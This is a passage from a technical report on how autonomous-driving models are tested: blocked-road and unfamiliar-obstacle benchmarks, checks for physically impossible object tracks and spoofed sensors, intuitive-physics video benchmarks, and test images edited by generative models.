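In FullyBlocked, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the car again has to wait 60 seconds. These scenes are all physically possible, but PlanT's harmonic mean still fell by 69.5 percent. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7 percent, but did not stop reliably.

In CustomObstacles, the car has to steer round unfamiliar objects in its lane. The harmonic means were 11.4 for HiP-AD, 11.7 for PlanT, 11.9 for SimLingo and 22.8 for TransFuser++. Steering round obstacles was already difficult for the models, which scored roughly 56 to 68 on the ordinary routes in this group, but unfamiliar objects made it much harder.

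These models had apparently learned to react to particular CARLA objects rather than to blocked space. When the researchers removed the warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to zero. PlanT's score fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones but left the sign. SimLingo hit people walking in its lane in 87 percent of runs, often while its language output described a car or cyclist that was not there.

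The picture may still have made the wall harder for TransFuser++, which managed some of the blocked roads but none of the walls. The difference could come from the picture or from the wall's unfamiliar shape. *Fail2Drive* cannot separate the two because it compares each wall only with an empty road. A third version of each route, with a brick wall in the same place, would isolate the effect of the picture.

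### LiDAR data that the model does not use

TransFuser++ drives into the wall even though it receives LiDAR points from it, as the Lexus did. Its other failures suggest two ways this can happen. On one fully blocked road, it detected a vehicle correctly but planned to continue at full speed. In CustomObstacles, the LiDAR data clearly showed an obstacle, but the model drew no box around it. Retraining the object detector might help with the unfamiliar obstacle but would not help on the blocked road, where detection already worked.

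So Rober's explanation is incomplete, because the software also has to act on the LiDAR's measurement of the wall. Autoware, described in the section on LiDAR, has a planner that stops for any cluster of points in the vehicle's path, even an unlabeled one. A rule like that would probably have stopped TransFuser++ at the wall, but it would also make the car stop for mirror phantoms, as Autoware did.

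### Printed images that need no reaction

*Fail2Drive* also tests for the opposite error, stopping when the car should drive on. In its ImageOnObject scenario, an advertisement or bus stop shows a red traffic light or a child in one of two sizes. This is an invariance test because the picture should not change the car's behaviour, whereas the wall should.

The published results combine these images with the rest of the robustness group, where TransFuser++ scored 93.7 and SimLingo 86.8. SimLingo and PlanT drove about 10 percent more slowly in this group, and PlanT swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way. High scores do not show that a model can recognise a picture as a picture, because a model that failed to notice the child would also drive on. A tester could add a real child at the same spot to check whether the model can tell the two apart.

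### Proving that a route is solvable

If every model fails a test, the test may be impossible. The researchers therefore extended PDMLite, a rule-based driving program, to handle the new scenarios, and it successfully completed 95.3 percent of the altered routes. PDMLite uses the true positions of objects, so its result shows that a car can drive those routes safely, but not that a camera could reveal the danger in time.

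The expert's failure proves even less about whether a scene is passable. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) narrowed a lane with a vending machine, and the expert hit it in every run although there was always room to pass. Instead of relying on the expert, they measure the free width of each scene and compare it with the width the car needs.

### When a crash scores better than a stop

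Bulat and colleagues also parked two cars so that they left a corridor between 3.64 metres wide and completely closed. Four of the 12 widths were too narrow to pass. With three runs at each, every model had 12 runs in which it should have stopped:

| Model | Stopped | Touched the parked cars | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 44.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 |
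| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 0 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 |

PlanT squeezed through without contact in its other three runs. SimLingo hit the cars every time but had the highest driving score, because the formula can penalize stopping more than a collision. A car that stops 40 percent of the way along the route scores 40, while one that hits a parked car and finishes scores $100 \times 0.6 = 60$. *Fail2Drive* avoids this problem in its blocked-road scenarios by removing the obstacle after a minute, so a car that waits can still score 100.

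TransFuser++ and HiP-AD nearly always stopped when parked cars closed the road, although neither ever passed the Wall scenario. This again suggests that unfamiliarity is a large part of the wall's difficulty. BridgeDrive, which had the best overall *Fail2Drive* result of the learned models, never stopped for the parked cars.

To score such decisions, Bulat and colleagues propose

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\big]$$

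A car that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always drives on scores at most 0.5. Across several kinds of scene, the expert scored 0.74, and TFv6, the best learned model on this measure, scored 0.60. A tester could run a similar gradual test on the printed wall by fading the photograph into plain brick in ten steps and finding the point at which the car no longer stops.

Few papers on later models report results for individual *Fail2Drive* scenarios. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that its model slows down and stops in FullyBlocked, where SimLingo often keeps its speed and crashes. The model was trained partly on situations from its own driving shortly before an expert had to take over. Its success rate across all the altered routes was about 8 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. The improvement on FullyBlocked does not show how the model would respond to a printed wall.

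### From CARLA to real roads

The Tübingen researchers argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads, and they do not claim that their results transfer directly. "Necessary" seems too strong. A model trained on real traffic might fail in CARLA because the images look artificial, and still stop for a real wall. Most of the tested models learned to drive in CARLA, where they encountered only a small set of obstacles, while a commercial system may have encountered thousands of kinds. The Cybertruck's stops show at least that a camera-based system can detect a printed wall.

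More realistic simulators could narrow the gap. *LaWanle* (2026) describes closed-loop benchmarks such as AlpaSim, which reconstruct scenes from real driving data and let a model drive for 20 to 100 seconds. Matched routes would be just as important there, because without an ordinary run from the same starting position, a tester could blame the printed wall for a crash that would have happened anyway. In *LaWanle*'s tests, turning the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Bulat and colleagues add that these simulators are still too expensive for their many repeated runs, and that nobody has found a way to verify the exact geometry of a reconstructed scene.

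The blocked-road failures resemble real crashes more closely than the printed-wall failure does. The 16 crashes that NHTSA reviewed involved emergency and maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene an average of 8 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking intervened in only about half of the 16 crashes. A track test should therefore include separate runs with a parked truck and a blank wall in the same place as the printed wall, mix the order of the runs and test each obstacle at least 20 times. If the car also hits the truck, its engineers should fix that failure before they work on the printed wall.

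## Objects that vanish, jump or pass through each other

Unlike a floating car, a car that jumps from one place to another can't be identified from a single image, because each video frame may be ordinary even when the change between frames is impossible. Engineers can check for such changes by applying written rules to the list of tracked objects. They can also train a model to predict how a recording continues and measure how much the prediction differs from the actual recording.

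### Limits on how objects move

Suppose a tracker places a car at position $p_n$ in frame $n$, and the frames are $\Delta t$ seconds apart. Its speed and acceleration are

$$v_n = \frac{\|p_{n+1}-p_n\|}{\Delta t}, \qquad a_n = \frac{\|p_{n+1}-2p_n+p_{n-1}\|}{\Delta t^2}$$

If a car moves 6 metres between frames 0.1 seconds apart, its speed is 60 m/s, or 216 km/h. A checker with a limit of 50 m/s rejects that movement. The checker has to use positions relative to the ground, because two cars each driving at 110 km/h towards each other have a relative speed of 61 m/s, which is over the limit.

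An acceleration limit is harder to use. Hard braking reaches about 8 to 10 m/s², but if the tracker misplaces a steadily moving car by 10 centimetres in one frame, the formula gives 20 m/s². The same error changes the computed speed by only 1 m/s. A checker therefore needs to smooth the path over several frames before it computes acceleration.

A speed violation proves that the output is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The detector may have misplaced the car, or the tracker may have swapped the labels of two cars 6 metres apart. If the tracker gives the car a new label after the jump, the speed rule misses the jump because no single track contains it. A persistence rule, which forbids a track to end in full view of the sensors, can catch this case.

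Solid objects also cannot share the same space. A single frame can show a violation if two 3D boxes overlap by more than the usual box error, but a low frame rate can miss the overlap. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long, drive at each other in one lane at 15 m/s each. At ten frames per second, they close 3 metres between frames, so their boxes overlap in about three frames as one passes through the other. At two frames per second, they close 15 metres between frames and may never overlap in the recording. Comparing the cars' order along the lane before and after would still reveal the violation.

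### Flickering and duplicate boxes

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned rules like these into short programs. A model assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, with zero meaning that it found no problem. For the flicker assertion, let $a_k(n)$ be 1 if the output contains object $k$ in frame $n$ and 0 if it does not. In every window of $T$ seconds,

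$$\sum_{n} |a_k(n) - a_k(n-1)| \le 1$$

A car may appear or disappear within the window, but it may not do both. Kang and colleagues drew 50 alarms at random for each assertion and checked them by hand:

| Assertion | What triggers it | Alarms caused by a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object disappears and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object shows up only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
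| Agree | Camera and LiDAR detections do not match | 98% |

The other flicker and appear alarms came from mistakes in matching boxes between frames. The percentages measure precision, so they do not show how many of the detector's errors the assertions missed or how often alarms would occur in ordinary driving. With only 50 samples, true precision could be 94 percent even when measured precision is 100 percent.

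The assertions found errors that a confidence threshold would miss, including some wrong boxes that ranked in the top 6 percent by confidence. The software can also propose corrections, for example by filling a gap with the average of the boxes before and after it. Retraining a detector on 1,000 frames of night-time street video with these automatic labels raised its average precision from 34.4 to 49.9. The test video came from the same camera on another day, so part of the gain may be adaptation to that street.

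The researchers left the flicker assertion out of their driving experiment because the nuScenes recordings had only two labelled frames per second. On a road, the assertion would also need an exception for occlusion, since a cyclist who rides behind a parked van disappears from view and then returns.

### Rules as logical formulas

A team with dozens of rules needs a common way to write them. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) developed spatio-temporal perception logic for this purpose in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. Its formulas combine "always" and "eventually" with statements about objects, classes and the overlap of boxes. They cite the 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, as motivation. The vehicle's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system kept changing its classification of her,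 so the vehicle could not predict her path.

One of their rules requires the system to give each new object a class within a second and then keep it. In six KITTI frames, a detector called SqueezeDet broke this rule by turning a cyclist into a pedestrian. Another rule concerns jumps. In simplified form, for every car $k$ with box $B_k$, it is always true that

$$\frac{\text{area}\big(B_k(n)\cap B_k(n+1)\big)}{\text{area}\big(B_k(n)\big)} \ge 0.1$$

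With the KITTI camera, a 4.5-metre car seen from the side at 20 metres is 162 pixels wide. If it crosses at 15 m/s, it moves 54 pixels in 0.1 seconds, and two thirds of its box still overlaps. A 6-metre jump moves it 216 pixels, which leaves no overlap. The overlap rule would work badly for pedestrians. A person half a metre wide at the same distance covers 18 pixels, and if the test vehicle turns at 20 degrees per second, the whole image shifts by 25 pixels between frames, so even a person standing still would break the rule.

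A logic has no detection or false-alarm rate of its own, because these depend on the thresholds in each formula. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules forbids an object's confidence from falling by more than 10 percent within two seconds unless the frame rate is low. They judged this rule too strict after one object in the six frames broke it. Their program also found inconsistent labels in KITTI's own annotations. It checks recordings, whereas *PerceMon* (2021) applies similar formulas while the perception system is running.

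### A person who moves like a car

Some errors produce smooth tracks that satisfy every speed limit. If a detector labels a car as a pedestrian in every frame, neither the class rule nor the overlap rule finds anything wrong. PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) describe in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, compares the label with the movement. A recurrent neural network $g$ predicts the class from the sequence of boxes alone, and the check requires

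$$g(b_1, b_2, \dots, b_n) = c$$

where $b_1$ to $b_n$ are the boxes and $c$ is the detector's class. In real-world tests with misleading patterns on screens or from projectors, PercepGuard detected 96 percent of the attacks on average. *FlyTrap* (2025) cites a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on ordinary tracks. The result was weaker in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), where other researchers built 147 sequences in which a detector mistook cars for pedestrians. PercepGuard's $F_1$ score there was 0.781.

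A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is high for a busy street. Suppose one track in 1,000 has the wrong class. Among 100,000 tracks, PercepGuard would flag 96 of the 100 misclassified ones but also 4,995 correctly classified ones, so only about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. People on electric scooters would probably cause some of the false alarms, because they look like pedestrians but move more like cyclists.

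*VOGUES* checks whether an object's parts, as well as its path, behave consistently over time. It reports an average detection rate of 96.78 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.29 percent. If one track in 1,000 is wrong, as before, about 3 percent of its alarms would be correct.

### Objects without a history

A LiDAR check can compare each detected object with a prediction from earlier scans. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) used a network called MotionNet to predict the current scene from the preceding scans. MotionNet divides the ground into cells and assigns each a category, such as vehicle, pedestrian or background. The check lays the detector's boxes over this map and flags a box if the most common category inside it differs from the detector's label.

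The researchers added a fake object about 8 metres ahead in 362 frames, leaving the earlier scans unchanged. They then counted how many of the fakes that the detector accepted were flagged by the check:

| Fake object | Flagged, PointPillars | Flagged, SECOND | Cells with the right category, real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% | 81–86% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% | 53–58% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% | 1–10% |

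The 95 percent for cyclists is much less impressive in light of the last column. MotionNet hardly ever predicted a cyclist where there was a real one, so a missing prediction is weak evidence that a cyclist is fake. You et al. do not report false alarms separately. For cars, they give a combined figure of about 92 percent for recognising fake and real objects, which suggests that the check made more mistakes on the real ones.

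The check adds only about 5 milliseconds per scan and, unlike the occlusion checks described earlier, doesn't need a view of the space behind the object. But it could flag a real child who runs out from behind a van, because the child also has no history. It may also miss a fake that persists, which soon acquires a history. You and colleagues tested only fakes that lasted a single frame, and the mirror phantoms in the LiDAR section passed a similar check, ADoPT, every time. Because the check can be wrong, You and colleagues recommend that the vehicle put avoiding a collision first.

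### Surprise as a distance

Written rules cover only the violations that somebody thought of, whereas a model that predicts video could in principle react to any violation. The test for this, called violation of expectation, comes from developmental psychology, where researchers show infants a possible and an impossible event and measure which one they look at longer.

For a video model, surprise is a distance between two lists of numbers. The model turns the frames so far into a representation and predicts the representation $\hat z$ of the next frames. It then computes the representation $z$ of the frames that actually follow:

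$$S = \sum_i |\hat z_i - z_i|$$

If the prediction is (0.2, 0.7) and the actual frames give (0.3, 0.1), the surprise $S$ is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The tester averages $S$ over each of two matched videos, one possible and one impossible. The model passes if the impossible video has the higher average, so guessing scores 50 percent. The videos are matched because a crowded street is harder to predict than an empty one even when nothing impossible happens.

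In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA this way. V-JEPA is a Meta model trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of ordinary videos. It picked the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on IntPhys and 66 percent on GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and in 62 percent on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels instead of representations, and two vision-language models scored close to chance.

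For individual constraints, the researchers compared a smaller V-JEPA with networks that had received no training:

| Constraint and benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuous path, IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Persistence, GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuous path, GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Support, GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |

Untrained networks know nothing about physics but scored 58.4 percent on support, so some GRASP pairs must also differ in simpler ways. V-JEPA was not significantly better than these networks at detecting objects that pass through each other or fail to react to a collision. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are rare in the training videos and that the model's frame rate may be too low to capture them. They also chose the number of past frames that gave the best result for each constraint,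 so the scores reflect favourable settings.

A vehicle has a harder task because it has no matched possible video for comparison, so it would need a fixed threshold for surprise. Garrido and colleagues found that the highest surprise in a video works better with such a threshold than the average does, but the scores for possible and impossible videos still overlapped. On IntPhys, the highest surprise averaged about 0.61 for videos with a broken path and 0.593 (standard deviation 0.034) for their possible versions. If the values follow a normal distribution, a threshold that catches half the impossible videos would also flag roughly three in ten possible ones. Surprise also peaks when ordinary objects enter the picture, which happens all the time on a road.

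### Teleportation and a change of colour

High surprise might also reflect any sudden change in the image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *LeWorldModel*. LeWorldModel is a small world model (15 million parameters) that predicts how a scene continues. It also receives the action that a simulated robot is about to take. The researchers tested it in three simple simulations: moving between two rooms, pushing a block, and handling a cube with a robot arm. In one version of each recording, objects jumped to random places. In another, an object abruptly changed colour.

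Surprise rose significantly at the jump in all three simulations ($p < 0.01$), while the rise at the colour change was smaller and not significant. This is evidence that the model responds more to position than to appearance. That would be useful on a road, where a car driving into the shadow of a bridge should cause less surprise than a car that jumps. But an average difference doesn't show how often the model would detect a jump, and jumps to random places are probably easier to detect than a 6-metre error in a busy lane.

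### Is video enough?

In late 2025, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) argued in the opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* that more video alone may not be enough. They used IntPhys2, a newer benchmark with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural occlusion. People classify its videos correctly 96.44 percent of the time. Four video models did little better than guessing:

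| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from cameras worn by three small children | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE | The same children's recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |

The last model came from Garrido and colleagues, who had reported that it scored above 70 percent on every constraint in the original IntPhys. Much of its earlier success therefore depended on that benchmark's simpler scenes. This matters for driving because the camera nearly always moves.

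Su and colleagues suggest adding data about the observer's own actions and movement, since children may learn physics partly by comparing what they do with what they see. Their experiment does not test this idea, and the architecture or the way of computing surprise could also explain why all four models scored close to chance. They also found that the surprise curves for possible and impossible videos looked very similar, so comparing their averages is sensitive to noise. Cars would be well suited to testing the proposal because they already record their speed and steering with the video.

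None of these three studies measured surprise on road video. A tester could remove a car for half a second from one copy of a dashcam clip. In a second copy, a passing lorry would hide the same car for just as long. The model's surprise should be higher on the first copy. A third copy, changed only in brightness, would show whether the model reacts to editing in general.

### Asking whether a video is possible

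Vision-language models have no surprise score that is easy to compare, so testers usually ask them questions. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImplausiBench, a benchmark of 150 real and 150 generated videos. Each generated video starts from the same frame as a real one but then breaks a physical constraint, such as by having an object teleport or pass through something solid. Each pair shares one question with seven possible answers, and the correct answer depends on which video the model receives.

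The researchers also asked the questions without showing any video. GPT-4o chose the right answer 22 percent of the time for the impossible videos, where guessing would give 14.3 percent. On an older benchmark, *Impossible Videos*, it scored 51.2 percent without a video, where guessing would give 20 percent, so a high score on that benchmark could come largely from the wording of the answers.

In the main test, the models said in their own words whether the events were possible and why, and people judged the answers. GPT-4o answered correctly for 84.7 percent of the real videos but only 32.7 percent of the impossible ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for 100 percent of the real videos and 41.3 percent of the impossible ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

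Motamed and colleagues then trained LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, with an added component that tracks points through the video. Its score on impossible videos rose from 3.3 to 52.7 percent, but its score on real videos fell from 98.7 to 47.3 percent. That many false alarms would make it useless as a detector in a car. Because every impossible video in the benchmark is generated and every possible one is real, a model could also improve its score by learning to recognise generated video.

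*PhyDetEx* examined how much the answers depend on what a model presumes about the source. The researchers showed InternVL2.5-26B the same videos with three different prompts:

| What the prompt said | Impossible videos recognised | Possible videos recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 65.2% | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| The video may be generated | 81.9% | 60.2% | 71.0% |
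| The video is generated | 90.5% | 51.5% | 71.0% |

The researchers conclude that the model has some knowledge of physics but overlooks violations when it assumes a video is real. Its explanations improved with the stronger prompts, which supports this conclusion. But its average accuracy hardly changed, so the prompts mainly made the model more likely to answer "impossible". Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on the impossible videos rose much less, from 51.2 to 56.1 percent.

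Training helped more than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,588 pairs of real and impossible videos. Some of the possible videos in the test set were also generated, so the model could not identify the impossible ones just by recognising generated video. It found 75.6 percent of the impossible videos, up from 57.2 percent, and its accuracy on the possible ones rose slightly, from 86.4 to 89.2 percent.

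A model that presumes a video is real would be correct about footage from a car's own camera, but this presumption is a problem if the camera records a projected pedestrian or a reflection. Before using such a model to review road recordings, a team should test it on real footage of these illusions, with the prompt planned for the review, and count the alarms it raises on ordinary drives.

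## Test scenes edited by generative models

Pasting can add a car to a street photograph, but it cannot fill in the road behind a car that the tester removes. A generative image editor can fill in the road, insert a pedestrian, or turn day into night, but the content it generates may break physical constraints that the tester meant to keep.

### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

Most of these editors are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to a huge number of images and train a network to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, guided by a text description, and the program subtracts a little of it until a picture remains.

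Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, compared three ways of editing images from a driving simulator. In instruction editing, the network receives the original image and a request such as "add trees". Their editor, InstructPix2Pix, makes three noise predictions at each step and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + s_I(\epsilon_I - \epsilon_0) + s_T(\epsilon_{IT} - \epsilon_I)$$

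Here $\epsilon_0$ uses neither input, $\epsilon_I$ uses only the image, and $\epsilon_{IT}$ uses the image and the instruction. The researchers set the weights to $s_I = 2$ and $s_T = 10$. If $s_T$ is too high, the edit can change the shape of the road, and if $s_I$ is too high, the edit may hardly appear.

Inpainting changes only the region that the tester masks. To remove a car, for example, a tester masks only the car. Baresi and colleagues kept the road and repainted everything else. Their third method adds noise to the inpainted image and has a second model redraw all of it, guided by the edges in the original. This blends the old and new parts better, but it can also change the road.

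### Physics errors that nobody asked for

A generative model edits a scene by reproducing patterns from its training images. The resulting shadows and object sizes are usually plausible, but this isn't guaranteed because no step computes where light falls or how far away an object is.

Suppose an editor adds a pedestrian to a KITTI image, with the feet 60 pixels below the horizon. By the formulas in the first section, a person 1.7 metres tall should be 62 pixels tall there. If the editor draws a figure 90 pixels tall, the image shows either a person two and a half metres tall or an ordinary person floating half a metre above the road.

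Removing an object causes other errors. An editor that repaints only the masked area leaves a removed car's shadow on the asphalt beside it, and *CrimEdit* (2025) notes that simple inpainting models often fill the mask with a new, unwanted object. *ObjectDrop* (2024) trained a model on 2,500 pairs of real photographs to remove an object's shadow and reflection along with it. Each pair shows a scene from the same spot before and after someone took one object away by hand.

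Editors still differ a lot in how well they do this. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, asked five people to rate three removal tools on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What the raters judged | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall realism | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Object gone and gap filled well | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
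| Shadows, reflections and glare gone | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Rest of the image unchanged | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |

ObjectClear can change pixels outside the mask, which probably explains its lead on shadows. Even with this tool, the researchers had to check the results and discard pairs with visible faults, such as the red glow of taillights remaining after the car was removed.

As with pasted objects, the driving model may react to faults like these instead of to the intended change. Baresi and colleagues may have seen this effect when they had DAVE-2, the steering network from the section on pasted objects, drive through simulated dust storms, forests and night scenes. With instruction editing, it collided 8 times and left its lane 66 times, compared with 3 collisions and 7 lane departures with inpainting. People had rated the instruction-edited images as the least realistic. The researchers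 suspect that the lack of realism misled the driving networks, but these images also differed more from the networks' training images, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

### One editing protocol, step by step

*SparseWAM* introduces a driving model that compresses each camera image into 16 short lists of numbers, called registers. Its developers edited 1,600 images, 400 in each of four categories, to find out what the registers respond to.

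They first chose daytime frames using the 3D boxes that came with the recordings. A frame qualified as "car-following" if a vehicle was 5 to 30 metres ahead and within 1.5 metres of the test car's centre line. It qualified as "open road" if no labelled road user was within 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to either side. These criteria ensured that each frame had either a car to remove or room to add a pedestrian.

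The image editor FLUX.2 then received one of four written instructions. It removed the lead vehicle from the car-following frames, changed those frames to show night or heavy rain, and added a walking pedestrian to the open-road frames. Each instruction also required it to keep the rest of the scene unchanged.

Two people checked that each edit was complete, that the road, the other road users and the viewpoint had not changed, and that the image looked photorealistic. They rejected 1.82 percent of the first attempts, or about 29 images, and replaced them. The accepted images may still contain traces of editing that are too faint for a person to see but that a network might pick up.

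Finally, the researchers passed the original image $x$ and the edited image $x'$ through an encoder that turns each into a long list of numbers $z$. The sensitivity to the edit is the relative change

$$S = \frac{\|z(x') - z(x)\|}{\|z(x)\|}$$

| Encoder | Numbers per image grouped into | $S$, car or pedestrian edited | $S$, night or rain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 3,936 patches | 0.297 | 0.692 | 0.43 |
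| V-JEPA 2.1 | 3,024 patches | 0.189 | 0.551 | 0.34 |
| Wan2.2 VAE | 756 patches | 0.206 | 1.061 | 0.19 |
| SparseWAM | 16 registers | 0.736 | 0.520 | 1.41 |

Only the registers responded more to road users than to weather and lighting. But the ratio puts the other encoders at a disadvantage because they describe the image patch by patch, and a car covers few patches while nightfall changes all of them. If removing a car replaces 5 percent of the patches with completely unrelated values, $S$ is only about $\sqrt{2 \times 0.05} = 0.32$, however well the encoder represents the car. Also, a large change in $z$ does not necessarily mean that the planned path changed.

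### How the plans changed

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) examined the planned path. For each of 1,000 scenes, a detector listed the visible objects and a vision-language model proposed at most one edit from a fixed list. This produced 615 edited images; for the other 385 scenes, the model proposed no edit or an invalid one. The most common edits were turning a green traffic light red (193 images) and adding a pedestrian (145). The planner then received the original and the edited image with the same route and the same record of recent motion.

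In one published pair, turning a traffic light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the planner responds correctly. The researchers also publish failures of their editing method and acknowledge that imperfect edits may confound their results. In one failure, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars, so any of these edits could have caused a change of plan.

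Another failure they list is a clearly visible stop sign that hardly shortened the planned path. It doesn't belong on the list, because if the edit is good, the planner has failed the test. A team that discards such pairs will miss the planner errors it is looking for.

The largest set of removals comes from Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*. They took 210 photographs from nuScenes and removed every detected object, one at a time, which gave 3,062 edited images. The model under test was NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which generates several possible paths for each image. They averaged these paths and measured how far the average moved:

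$$AD = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\|\bar p_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar p_t^{\,\text{original}}\right\|$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the average planned position at time step $t$.

| Removed object | Number | Average shift of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m |

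Removing a red light shifted the plan by 0.76 metres on average, and removing a green one shifted it by 0.23 metres, which makes sense because a red light constrains the car more. It is harder to explain why a tennis racket had the most influence in one scene. When the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, only 5.7 percent of the objects kept the same rank within their scene, so some of the measured shift is probably random variation between the generated paths. Running the model twice on the same unedited photograph would show how large that variation is.

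Editing artefacts may explain some of the plan shifts in Panda and colleagues' data, although the team assumes that photorealistic inpainting rules this out. Removing larger objects tended to shift the plan more, but it also required generating more pixels. The last stage of Alpamayo 1 amplified the small differences it received by a median factor of 47 to 106, so a faint editing trace might be enough to move the path. Repainting a patch of empty road with a mask of the same size would have tested this. Even without the edits, the model's input was unusual, because the researchers blanked the other cameras and supplied a single still image.

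Manalu and colleagues removed only objects that a model's written explanation had named as relevant to its driving. They tested AutoVLA and two versions of Alpamayo, R1 and the later 1.5. After the edit, the new explanations no longer treated the object as present, but the planned path did not always match them. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation described moving right around a stopped truck. After the truck was removed, the new explanation described moving left, but the planned path stayed about the same. A tester who scored only the text would have wrongly recorded a change in the car's path.

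### Screening for plausibility

Human review is slow, so Baresi and colleagues built an automatic filter. A segmentation network marks the road in the original and the edited image, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how well the two road shapes match. The filter discards any image below 0.9. To check it, the researchers asked people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs, and at least two thirds of the raters agreed on 87 of them:

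| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Filter rejects | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports the three wrongly accepted images as 3 percent of the total, but a tester may care more that they are 13 percent of the 23 bad images. The filter also checks only the road, so it would accept an image with a floating car or a missing shadow.

In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) controlled where the editor inserted objects by marking the left, centre and right of the lane in each of 29 street scenes and giving it these coordinates. The editor then inserted 50 kinds of obstacle, from dogs to fallen trees. If an image turned out badly, they started again from the original, because repeated edits can make an image drift from it.

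Five people then rated 250 of the synthetic images and 75 real ones, without being told which were which. On scales from 1 to 5, the synthetic images averaged 4.31 for realism and 4.47 for plausibility, compared with 4.58 and 4.63 for the real ones. The median rating was at least 4 on both scales for 91.2 percent of the synthetic images.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether the synthetic images lead to the same conclusions as real ones, which is more useful to a tester than a realism score. Models had to choose a suitable action, such as slowing down and moving left. Their rankings on the 75 real images and on synthetic ones matched closely, with a correlation of 0.93. After one small model was trained on ordinary driving, its accuracy fell from 50.3 to 32.4 percent on all the synthetic images and from 49.3 to 30.7 percent on the real ones, so editing artefacts cannot be the main reason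 for the drop.

Some of the edited images are paired with a control image of the same scene. The editor put a pothole in one copy of a street and a harmless dark stain in the other, or an upright cardboard box in one and a flat piece of cardboard in the other. Because both copies contain a similar kind of edit, editing traces alone cannot explain why a model avoids the pothole and drives over the stain.

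Generated video needs checks on motion as well. *WorldLens* scores video on 24 measures. People rate physical plausibility from 1 to 10, based on continuous motion, correct occlusion, stable contact between objects and consistent light. The researchers used such ratings, with written reasons, to train an automatic rater. They found that generators with convincing textures often violate physics.

Some of the automatic measures would not detect the violations described in this report. One compares depth maps from Depth Anything V2 in successive frames and gives higher scores when depth changes smoothly, so a car that hangs steadily in the air could score well. The same network also predicted pits in flat street paintings.

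### Computing the consequences of an edit

Some edits should change far more than the edited object. If a tester adds a hump to the road, the cars on it should rise and tilt, and so should the camera. *TerrainForge* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates these effects instead of leaving them to an image generator.

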